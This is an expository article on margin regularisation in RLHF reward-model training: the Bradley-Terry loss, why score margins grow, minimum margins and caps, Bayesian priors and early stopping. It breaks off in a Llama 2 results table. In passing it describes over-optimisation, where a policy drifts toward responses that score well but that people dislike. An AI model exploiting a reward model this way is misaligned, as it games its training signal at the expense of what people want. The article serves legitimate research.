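# Margin Regularisation in Reward-Model Training for RLHF

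## Reward models, preference scores and margins

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models using people's judgements about which responses are better. It suits goals that are hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or a sensible tone. The judgements are used to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every response a numerical score, and the language model learns from these scores. Margin regularisation is a group of changes to reward-model training that aim to keep the gap between the scores of a better response and a worse one within bounds.

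RLHF usually has three stages, as in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. First, people write example answers to prompts, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate them. Second, people compare several responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned language model, now called the policy, so that the reward model gives its responses high scores. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for the first stage, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third. The third-stage prompts had no human labels, so that stage used the reward model's scores in place of human judgments.

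### From a language model to a score

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model. The original layer turns the model's internal representation of a text (the hidden state) into a number for every word or word fragment that could come next. The new one is a linear layer with a single output. The model reads a prompt and a response together, and the new layer turns the hidden state at the final position into one number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. This number is the score, written r(x, y) for prompt x and response y.

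A reward model is normally initialised from a model close to the policy. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models, reports that the developers started from checkpoints of the chat model because they feared that a mismatch in knowledge between the two models could lead to high scores for invented facts. The two models need not be the same size. The InstructGPT team used only reward models of 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model of 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

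The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. In the standard set-up, the reward model is trained only on which response was preferred, not on how strong the preference was.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from such pairs to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the training loss from it. Every item i has a hidden strength p_i greater than zero, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is the exponential of a score, this becomes

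$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. This difference is the score margin:

$$\Delta = r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Training then looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss (also called the ranking loss), averaged over all pairs:

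$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log(1 + e^{-\Delta}).$$

Under this model, a margin is the logarithm of the odds that a judge picks the preferred response, so each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Score margin Δ | Predicted probability of preference | Odds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.313 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 148 to 1 | 0.007 |

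At Δ = 0, the reward model gives each response a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.693. If the model ranks the pair incorrectly, Δ is negative and the loss exceeds 0.693. Increasing Δ from 2.2 to 5 more than doubles the margin but raises the predicted probability only from 0.90 to 0.993. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows but never reaches zero, which is why margins grow, as the next section discusses.

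Agreement between human labellers gives a rough idea of what margins the data would justify. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. On the crude assumption that all pairs were equally hard and each labeller independently picked the better response with the same probability, that probability would be about 0.84 and the corresponding margin about 1.6. Real pairs vary a great deal, and some surely deserve a margin of 5, but a reward model with margins of 5 on most of its pairs would predict far more agreement than those labellers showed.

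### What the loss leaves open

The probabilities and the loss depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes neither. A reward model with scores of 3 and 2 is equivalent to one with scores of 103 and 102. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and developers choose it. InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores before reinforcement learning so that the human-written demonstrations had an average score of 0.

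Doubling every score doubles every margin and raises a predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.88. This changes the Bradley-Terry loss but not accuracy, the usual test of a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs on which the sign of the score difference agrees with the sign of the true difference in quality. A margin of 0.01 therefore counts as a success just as a margin of 10 does. The InstructGPT reward models reached an accuracy of 72.4% on the preferences of labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% on those of other labellers, and both figures would be the same if every score were a hundred times larger.

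A developer who picks reward models by accuracy checks only the order of the scores. The third stage of RLHF also uses the size of the differences between scores, so there is reason to regularise those margins.

### Why the size of the scores matters to the policy

Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it alone, with no second response beside it, and the algorithm makes responses with high scores more likely. The standard objective, in one line, is

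$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the model it started from, usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Without it, the policy can drift towards odd responses that score well but that people dislike, a failure known as over-optimisation.

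The objective has an exact solution, derived in the regularisation chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The best policy gives each response its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For two responses to the same prompt it follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times e^{\Delta/\beta},$$

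where Δ is the score of the first response minus that of the second. The margin sits in an exponent, and β, usually a small number, divides it. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 multiplies the relative probability of the better response by about 22,000. A margin of 2 multiplies it by roughly 485 million. Real training runs stop after a limited number of steps (between 200 and 400 iterations for the *Llama 2* policies), so nobody should expect to measure such ratios. They do show how strongly the objective depends on a quantity that accuracy ignores.

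A developer can easily correct scores that are all too large by shrinking them or raising β, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. In *Llama 2* the developers whitened the scores, shifting and rescaling them to a standard mean and spread, to make training more stable and to balance the scores against the KL penalty. They set β at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

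Uneven margins are harder to deal with. A reward model might give a margin of 5 to a pair of nearly identical answers, one slightly better worded, and a margin of 1 to a pair in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its accuracy on them is perfect, but the policy can gain five times as much score from the better wording as from the correct answer. Dividing all scores by five does not change that ratio.

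Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* that the ranking loss trains a reward model to predict which of two responses is better, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how much better it is. They object that the loss widens the score gap on every pair without constraint, so two responses that hardly differ can end up with very different scores.

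Under the Bradley-Terry model, a large margin Δ means that judges would choose the same response almost every time, not that the response is much better. Nearly everyone will prefer a text without a spelling mistake to the same text with one, so the model correctly assigns that pair a large margin, though the improvement is trivial. Reinforcement learning, however, uses the margin as a measure of how much better the response is. Even a reward model that fitted human choices perfectly would therefore give the policy a somewhat distorted signal about which improvements matter. Much of the difference between methods in this field is in whether they correct for this, and with what extra information.

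Small margins can also slow training. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the spread of the scores over the responses that the policy is likely to give to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses, so it measures typical margins on the policy's own output. They prove that when this variance is low at the start of training, the policy improves slowly, however accurate the reward model is. Their lower bound on the time needed for a fixed improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so it doubles when the variance is eight times smaller. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small learning steps, which real training lacks, but their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with it. Shrinking all margins towards zero would therefore be a poor way to correct margins that are too wide.

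### Three uses of the word "margin"

The literature uses "margin" for three different quantities, and two of them push the training in opposite directions.

"Margin" most commonly refers to the predicted gap Δ, which the reward model produces and which changes during training. Lambert uses the term this way when he suggests that readers train a small reward model and watch whether the "reward margin" grows, which he presents as something to look for in a working run. Zhou and colleagues warn about growth in the same quantity. Both can be right, because the gap has to grow at first but can later become too wide.

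A minimum margin, written m, is a number that the developer subtracts from Δ inside the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m).$$

The *Llama 2* reward models used this loss, with a larger m where annotators had rated one response as significantly better and a smaller m where the two were close. In Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation for a widely used training library, "margin" is a column of the dataset. The example fills it with the difference between two annotated scores, so the margin comes from the annotators and not from the model in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the purpose of m as ensuring a "minimum gap". "Ensuring" is a little strong, because the gap can still be smaller than m, though the loss is then higher. A pair with Δ = m has a loss of 0.693, the same as a pair with no gap under the ordinary loss.

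A margin cap, written Δ*, works from the other side. Zhou and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which grows as Δ approaches the cap and passes it:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(\Delta^* - \Delta).$$

In their method, the prior constraints-based reward model (PCRM), the cap for each pair depends on how similar the two responses are.

The figures below, calculated from the three formulas, show the loss for a single pair with a minimum margin of 1 or a cap of 3.

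| Score margin Δ | Ordinary loss | With minimum margin m = 1 | With cap Δ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.742 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.440 |
| 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.263 | 0.476 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 2.134 |

A minimum margin raises the loss at every Δ, but the loss still falls as Δ grows, so training pushes harder to widen the gap and never pushes to narrow it. With a cap, the loss falls at first and then rises, and it is already rising at Δ = 2.2, well below the cap. Training on the capped loss therefore narrows a gap of 5.

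The minimum margin in *Llama 2* and the cap proposed by Zhou and colleagues both count as regularisation, and Lambert places the *Llama 2* loss under that heading. Both are meant to make the gap between scores depend on the pair of responses. The *Llama 2* loss is meant to widen the gap where the responses differ more, and the cap is meant to narrow it where they differ less. The minimum margin needs annotators to record how strongly they prefer a response, an expense to which Zhou and colleagues object, while their cap needs only the text of the two responses.

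## Why score margins grow, and the theoretical case for bounding them

The standard Bradley-Terry loss has no finite optimum on a pair with a single label, because widening the margin between the two scores always lowers the loss. How far margins grow depends on how long training lasts, how consistent the labels are, and how the pairs share the model's weights. Larger margins are not necessarily harmful, and the theoretical arguments for bounding them vary considerably in strength.

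### A slope that never reaches zero

Gradient descent trains a model in small steps, each of which moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The steeper the loss, the larger the step. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the slope with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = -\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Here σ(−Δ) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the response the labeller rejected. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.10 at 2.2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The gradient towards a wider margin therefore shrinks quickly as the margin grows, but it never reaches zero or changes direction.

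The speed of growth is easiest to work out for one pair, with the margin as the only quantity that changes and with steps so small that time runs continuously. Then dΔ/dt = 1/(1 + e^Δ). Starting from a margin of 0 at time 0, integration gives

$$\Delta + e^{\Delta} = t + 1.$$

| Training time t | Score margin Δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0010 |
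| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

After the first few units of time, the exponential term dominates and Δ is close to log t, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to the margin. Zhou and colleagues are right that the loss does not bound the margin, but doubling a margin of 6.9 takes a thousand times as much training.

Contradictory labels for the same pair keep its margin from growing without limit. Suppose that a share p of labellers choose the first response and the rest choose the second, and that the training data contain all their choices. The slope of the loss becomes σ(Δ) − p, which is zero when the predicted probability equals p. With p = 0.75, the margin settles at 1.10, however long training lasts. Unlimited growth thus comes from having only one label for each pair, because the loss on that pair keeps falling as the predicted probability of the label approaches 1.

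### Growth when pairs share weights

A reward model computes the margins of all pairs from the same weights, so training on one pair changes the margins of the others. The simplest case to analyse is a model with everything frozen except the final linear layer. The score is then w · φ(x, y), where w is the layer's weights and φ is the hidden state. The margin is w · u, where u is the hidden state of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on this model amounts to logistic regression, a standard classification method, on the differences u.

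Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in this case. They assume that the data are separable, meaning that some choice of w ranks every training pair correctly. Any such w can be multiplied by a larger number to lower the loss further, so no finite w is best. They prove that the loss goes to zero while the length of w and every single margin go to infinity, and that

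$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t).$$

The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. The smallest margins in the data therefore grow like log t, just as for the single pair, and a pair with ŵ · u = 3 gets a margin of about 3 log t. Late in training, the ratio between two margins depends on where the pairs lie in the space of hidden states, and not on how strongly people preferred one response, because the data do not record that.

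This result bears on the complaint that nearly identical responses end up with very different scores. If the hidden states of one pair differ a tenth as much as those of another, and the same feature separates both pairs, the first margin stays at a tenth of the second. If unrelated features separate the two pairs, the margins grow independently, and the similar pair takes a hundred times as long to reach a given margin because the rate depends on the squared length of u. At t = 1,000 the similar pair has a margin of 2.2 and the other pair 6.9. At t = 1,000,000 the margins are 9.2 and 13.8, and their ratio approaches 1 with further training, so similarity delays the growth of a margin but does not limit it. In real training the hidden states change too, so the model can also learn to make those of similar responses more different.

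Whether the weights converge depends on whether the data are separable. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) explains that gradient descent converges to a single bounded solution if the loss on the data is strongly convex (curved upwards in every direction), whereas on separable data only the direction of the weights converges. A single linear layer will often fail to rank every pair correctly in a large preference dataset. A network with billions of trainable parameters can probably rank them all if it is trained for long enough, provided that each pair has only one label, so that no pair has conflicting labels.

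The proof assumes a fixed step size below a certain limit, but *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) finds the same limiting direction with much larger steps. The choice of algorithm matters more than the step size. Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods such as Adam lead to a different direction. Their extension to deep networks covers only the training of a single layer, under restrictions. For a real reward model, unbounded and roughly logarithmic growth is a well-supported expectation but has not been proven.

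### One comparison and an infinite gap

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1957 theorem by Ford that gives the exact condition for finite estimates when every item has its own score. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. An item that wins all its comparisons violates this condition, and its estimated score goes to infinity.

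Preference data for reward models routinely violate the condition for a finite best fit. When a labeller ranks nine responses to a prompt once, the top response beats the other eight and loses to none. If the nine scores were free parameters, the best fit would put infinite gaps between all of them. In practice, only shared weights and limited training time keep the scores finite.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses an example with three options to show how much harm this can do. The options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, so they prefer option 1 to either of the others with probability 0.73. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times but options 1 and 3 only once.

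With a thousand comparisons, the estimate of the first gap will be close to the true value of 1, with a standard error of about 0.07. With a single comparison, the fitted gap between options 1 and 3 is plus infinity if option 1 wins (probability 0.73) and minus infinity if option 3 wins (probability 0.27). The true gap is 1, so the error is infinite either way. If option 3 wins, the sign is wrong too, and a policy that simply maximises the score will choose option 3, which is worth nothing.

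Their Theorem 2.2 generalises the example. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fitted scores exceeds that of the true scores by at least C, where C can be arbitrarily large. The proof sets the chance of drawing the rare pair in each comparison at 1/n. The pair then appears exactly once with probability at least 0.36, and the worse option wins that comparison with probability at least 0.26, so both happen with probability at least 0.09.

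More data would not remove the problem, because the construction makes the rare pair rarer as n grows. The same paper notes that the estimates converge to the true rewards if the sampling rates are fixed. The failure occurs when some comparisons are very rare, as they are in language-model training, where almost every response is unique. However, the example scores each option separately, while a reward model can learn about a rarely compared response from similar ones.

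A bound on the gap would correct its size but not its sign. Suppose a policy starts by choosing each of three options a third of the time, and we apply the KL-penalised solution with β = 1, holding the uncertain gap at 1.1 in either direction. If the single comparison is wrong, the trained policy chooses the best option 23% of the time with the bound and 0% with an infinite gap. If the comparison is right, it chooses the best option 59% of the time with the bound and 73% with an infinite gap. The bound therefore avoids the 0% outcome but, because the comparison is right more often than not, slightly lowers the average from 53% to 49%.

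### Margins and rates of agreement

The most direct argument for finite margins is that the Bradley-Terry model defines a margin as the log-odds that a person would choose the preferred response. The correct margin is 1.10 if 75% of people would choose it, 2.20 if 90% would, and 4.60 if 99% would. An infinite margin is correct only when everyone agrees, so a model whose margins keep growing moves away from the correct margin on every pair where some people disagree.

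Large score gaps raise the loss on pairs outside the training data. A hypothetical reward model might rank 70% of such pairs correctly, close to the InstructGPT figures, and give every pair a gap of the same size, whether it ranks the pair correctly or not. Its average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the gap is 0.85. With a gap of 2.2 the loss is 0.77, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every pair a gap of zero. With a gap of 5 the loss is 1.51, although accuracy is still 70%. Real reward models tend to have smaller gaps on the pairs they misrank, so their losses rise less steeply as gaps grow, but they still rise.

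Matching agreement makes the scores accurate predictions of choices but not measures of quality, so a corrected spelling mistake would keep its large margin. The size of the margins also depends on the function that turns score gaps into probabilities. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that analysts usually fix this function in advance and that it may be wrong. The older Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the cumulative normal distribution in place of the sigmoid. In that model, 75% agreement corresponds to a gap of 0.67 and 99% agreement to a gap of 2.33. The larger gap is 3.4 times the smaller, compared with 4.2 times in the Bradley-Terry model, so a bound derived from agreement rates depends on which function the developer uses.

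Sometimes no set of scores matches the agreement rates. Fang and colleagues give the example of cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors. If 75% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 75% prefer C to A, each of the three margins should be 1.10, but the margins (A minus B, B minus C and C minus A) must add up to zero.

A bound can also be too tight for pairs on which people nearly all agree. Where 99% of people agree, a reward model held to a margin of 3 predicts one dissenter in 21 instead of one in 100. This adds only 0.023 to the lowest possible expected loss on the pair, whereas a margin of 5 on a pair with 75% agreement adds 0.69, about thirty times as much. The effect on reinforcement learning may be more serious, because the near-unanimous pairs probably include many in which one answer is plainly false or harmful. A uniform limit of 3 reduces the margin on a pair with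 99% agreement from 4.2 times the margin on a pair with 75% agreement to 2.7 times. This is a good reason to let the bound vary from pair to pair, if the developer can tell which pairs are nearly unanimous.

### How little a comparison reveals about a large gap

The Fisher information of an observation measures how much it helps to estimate a quantity. For one comparison in the Bradley-Terry model, it is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is also the curvature of the loss. A comparison therefore helps most to estimate the margin when the two responses are equally good, and if one response wins 99 times out of 100, another win adds almost nothing to the estimate. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons of the same pair needed to estimate its margin with a standard error of 0.5.

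| True margin Δ | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 2.2 | 0.090 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 600 |

For large margins, the information shrinks in proportion to e^(−Δ), so the data requirement grows exponentially. This feeds into guarantees about reward models. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a reward that is linear in known features and prove a bound which, stated informally, is

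$$\|\hat{\theta} - \theta^{*}\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here θ* is the vector of true weights, θ̂ is the fitted vector, d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The subscript Σ means that an error in any direction is weighted by how much the compared pairs differ in that direction.

The constant C depends on the size of the rewards. The paper assumes feature vectors no longer than L and weight vectors no longer than B, so each score lies between −LB and LB and a margin can reach 2LB. The usual proof of such a bound uses the lowest curvature of the loss that these assumptions permit, which is roughly e^(−2LB) and occurs at a margin of 2LB. A constant obtained this way therefore grows exponentially with the permitted range. Raising the largest permitted margin from 2 to 5 reduces the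 guaranteed curvature by a factor of about 16.

This calculation describes the worst case. Real datasets normally give better estimates because they contain many close pairs, which carry nearly the full information of 0.25 and help to determine the weights that the distant pairs also use. The assumption is also about the true rewards, so if people really are nearly unanimous on some pairs, forcing the fitted margins into a narrow range makes the estimate wrong without making the guarantee apply.

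The data can hardly distinguish a margin of 5 from a margin of 6, because the predicted probabilities are 0.993 and 0.998. Which margin a trained model produces depends mostly on the length of training and the geometry of the hidden states. The difference does not matter for prediction, but the policy gains 20% more from the larger margin. A limit in this range would discard very little information.

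In the 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues also prove that a pessimistic method, which marks down responses that the data cover poorly, yields a nearly optimal policy. They note in their later paper on the three-option example that this proof requires bounded rewards, which a neural network does not necessarily provide. When they simulated 10 and 20 options with 60 comparisons, the pessimistic method overfitted just as ordinary training did, and they suspect that the lack of a bound was the cause.

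A bound is not sufficient, though. The 2023 paper assumes bounded rewards throughout, yet it still gives cases where a policy that maximises the ordinary fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the data contain. Those cases also call for caution about responses that labellers rarely compared, which a limit on margins does not provide.

### Margins in the exponent of the policy

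The optimal KL-penalised policy multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(Δ/β). If the margin Δ is the log-odds of agreement, this factor is the odds of agreement raised to the power 1/β. The table shows the effect for three penalty strengths.

| People who prefer the first response | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 9 | 59,049 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |
| 99% | 99 | 9,801 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
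| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The last row is central to an argument by Azar and colleagues in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). When a preference is deterministic, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect on that pair. The penalty weakens gradually as preferences become closer to deterministic. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) cite the same work in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* when they describe how preference probabilities under a Bradley-Terry reward model can converge to 1.

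This can happen even when people aren't unanimous. If 75% of people prefer a response but the dataset contains only one label for the pair, the observed agreement is 100%. A reward model that fits this label completely will place the pair in the last row of the table instead of the first, where it belongs.

A developer can calculate from β how far the policy can move from the starting model only if the scores are bounded. If all scores for a prompt lie within a range R, the optimal policy cannot multiply the probability of any response by more than e^(R/β), and its KL divergence from the starting model is at most R/β. For example, if R is 3 and the developer wants no response to become more than a thousand times as likely, β must be at least about 0.43.

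Capping the margins of training pairs does not guarantee this range. For example, if A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 3, then A beats C by 6, and the loss penalises that gap only if the data contain the pair A and C. The policy can also produce responses unlike any in the training data, and the cap does not apply to those. To guarantee a range, the developer would have to bound the scores themselves.

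Training also never reaches the limit described in the infinite row, because margins grow logarithmically, reward-model training ends early, and reinforcement learning stops long before the policy is optimal. The argument is strongest for datasets in which single labels leave some margins inflated and others about right, because a higher β cannot correct that unevenness.

### A loss with a finite optimum

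Bayesian statistics offers a way to avoid infinite gaps without choosing a limit by hand. Fang and colleagues list two classical remedies for data that violate Ford's condition: a ridge penalty on the squared size of the scores, and a prior distribution over the scores. Hong and colleagues apply such a prior to a reward model and prove that the resulting loss has a finite optimum.

Their model reads a number N of example preferences before it judges a new pair, so that users can change its standards without retraining it. For each response it produces two numbers, a utility and a confidence. Together, the numbers for a pair define a Beta distribution, a common distribution for an unknown probability, over the chance that people prefer the first response. The mean of the distribution is μ = σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two utilities, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. A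 second parameter, τ, sets how narrow the distribution is. The loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}[\log z] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Beta}(\mu\tau,(1-\mu)\tau)\,\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_0,\beta_0)\big),$$

where z is the unknown probability, Beta(α₀, β₀) is the prior and λ sets the weight of the penalty. (β₀ is a parameter of the prior and has nothing to do with the β of reinforcement learning.) The first term favours confidence in the observed label, and the second charges for moving away from the prior.

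Their Theorem 3.2 gives the unique minimum for any positive λ:

$$\mu^{*} = \frac{\alpha_0 + 1/\lambda}{\alpha_0 + \beta_0 + 1/\lambda}, \qquad \tau^{*} = \alpha_0 + \beta_0 + \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The proof starts by multiplying the prior density by z^(1/λ), which gives another Beta distribution, up to a constant factor, with parameters α₀ + 1/λ and β₀. The whole loss then equals λ times the KL divergence from the model's distribution to this new one, plus a constant, so it is smallest when the two distributions coincide. This is equivalent to updating the prior with the label counted as 1/λ observations.

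Hong and colleagues use a uniform prior, with α₀ = β₀ = 1, for which the optimal margin is log(1 + 1/λ). With λ = 1, the margin is 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 2/3, the standard Bayesian estimate after one observation. With λ = 0.5 the margin is 1.10, the same as for 75% agreement, and with λ = 0.1 it is 2.40. They also prove that the penalty's push against a wider margin grows without limit as μ approaches 1, in proportion to 1/(1 − μ). In the ordinary loss, the push towards a wider margin shrinks to zero as μ approaches 1, but nothing opposes it.

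The theorem covers a single comparison whose mean and confidence the optimiser can set freely. It does not show that a network with shared weights reaches the optimum on each pair. For a given λ and prior, the optimum is also the same for every pair, so the target margin is the same whether the two responses are nearly identical or very different, and whether or not people are unanimous about them. A finite optimum in reward-model training limits the scores on training pairs, but over-optimisation depends on what a policy later does with scores on its own responses, so Hong and colleagues go too far in concluding that the result guarantees that reward-model over-optimisation is prevented.

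They tested the penalty's contribution by reversing the labels on a varying share of the example preferences and checking how closely the share of the model's decisions that followed the reversed standard matched the share of reversed examples. With 32 examples, the average mismatch was 0.26 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and 0.25 for the Beta distribution without the penalty. A constant penalty reduced it to 0.14, and a penalty divided by N reduced it to 0.10. Nearly all of the improvement evidently came from the penalty rather than the Beta distribution. However, at 32 examples the penalty divided by N is lighter than the constant one and permits larger margins, so the test does not support the idea that a tighter bound is better.

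### Stopping after one epoch

A much simpler way to limit margins is to stop training early. Developers usually train a reward model for a single epoch, or one pass through the data, because the InstructGPT team and others saw the loss on test data rise after that. If margins grow like log t and training ends at a small t, a margin-limiting loss may have little left to correct.

Zhu and colleagues give this practice a theoretical basis in the setting where every option has its own score. Starting from equal scores, they take one gradient step on the whole dataset. The gap between two options' scores is then the step size times the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). In the three-option example, option 1 wins about 731 of its thousand comparisons with option 2. Even if it loses its only comparison with option 3, its net wins are about 461, against 1 for option 3. One step therefore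 ranks option 1, the best option, first, whereas full training on the same data puts it infinitely far behind option 3.

Early stopping does better than a cap here because it corrects the sign of the score gaps as well as their size. The resulting gaps are still poor measures of quality, since they reflect how often labellers compared an option as much as how good it is. Zhu and colleagues note that scores after one step may be far from the truth, so they propose an algorithm that replaces the labels with the model's predictions as training goes on.

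Their experiments with neural networks agree with the one-epoch rule. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard, used it to label pairs from a public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those labels. With the ordinary loss, overfitting began after one to two epochs. On a second dataset, of summaries, test accuracy did not drop much.

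In one epoch, the model trains on each pair only once, so it has little opportunity to memorise individual labels. The weights on features that many pairs share, such as response length, receive thousands of updates. These weights usually stop growing on their own, because such features seldom predict the choice perfectly. If the longer response wins 60% of the time and length is the only feature, the margin it contributes settles at 0.41. Training for one epoch on a large and varied dataset should therefore already produce moderate margins. However, stopping early affects the whole dataset, so it cannot narrow the margins between similar responses while leaving the others wide, as pair-specific methods are supposed to do.

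### Large margins in classical learning theory

Bounding score margins may seem odd, because classification theory favours large margins. In the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the limiting vector ŵ is the solution of the support vector machine, a classifier that keeps the nearest examples as far from the boundary as possible. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses this result to explain why gradient descent finds solutions that work on new data, because standard bounds imply that predictors with a large margin generalise well.

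Those bounds use a normalised margin, which is the smallest Δ in the data divided by the length of the weight vector. Doubling all the weights doubles every score margin but leaves the normalised margin unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the distinction between the scale and the direction of the weights as essential, because on separable data the scale grows forever while the direction converges. Classical theory is about the direction, so it does not justify score margins that are large only because the weights are large.

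But scale and direction are not fully independent during training, so a bound that stops the weights from growing may also stop their direction from improving. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls like 1/t while the normalised margin approaches its best value only at a rate of 1/log t. The direction can therefore keep improving long after the loss has become tiny, even while the validation loss is rising. They also note that a regularisation penalty of fixed strength generally leads to a solution other than the one with the largest normalised margin, and there is no reason to expect a cap on the score margin to do better. A developer who wanted smaller scores without losing the improvement in direction could train without a bound and divide the scores by a constant afterwards, but uneven margins would remain as uneven as before.

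Bounding margins probably loses little on preference data. As margins grow, the pairs with the smallest margins dominate training. A pair with a margin of 5 contributes about 150 times as much to the gradient as a pair with a margin of 10. In a dataset with clean labels, these hardest pairs mark the true boundary. But where labellers disagree as often as InstructGPT's did, many of them will be near-ties or choices that another labeller would have reversed, and they will determine the direction of the weights in a model that trains long enough to approach the largest normalised margin.

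## Minimum margins added to the ranking loss

The best-known minimum margin is in *Llama 2*, which sets m in the loss −log σ(Δ − m) according to annotators' ratings. Meta's annotators rated their preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better or unsure". For the helpfulness reward model, *Llama 2* compares a small and a large set of values for m with a model trained without m.

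| Rating | Small m | Large m | Accuracy without m | Accuracy with small m | Accuracy with large m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

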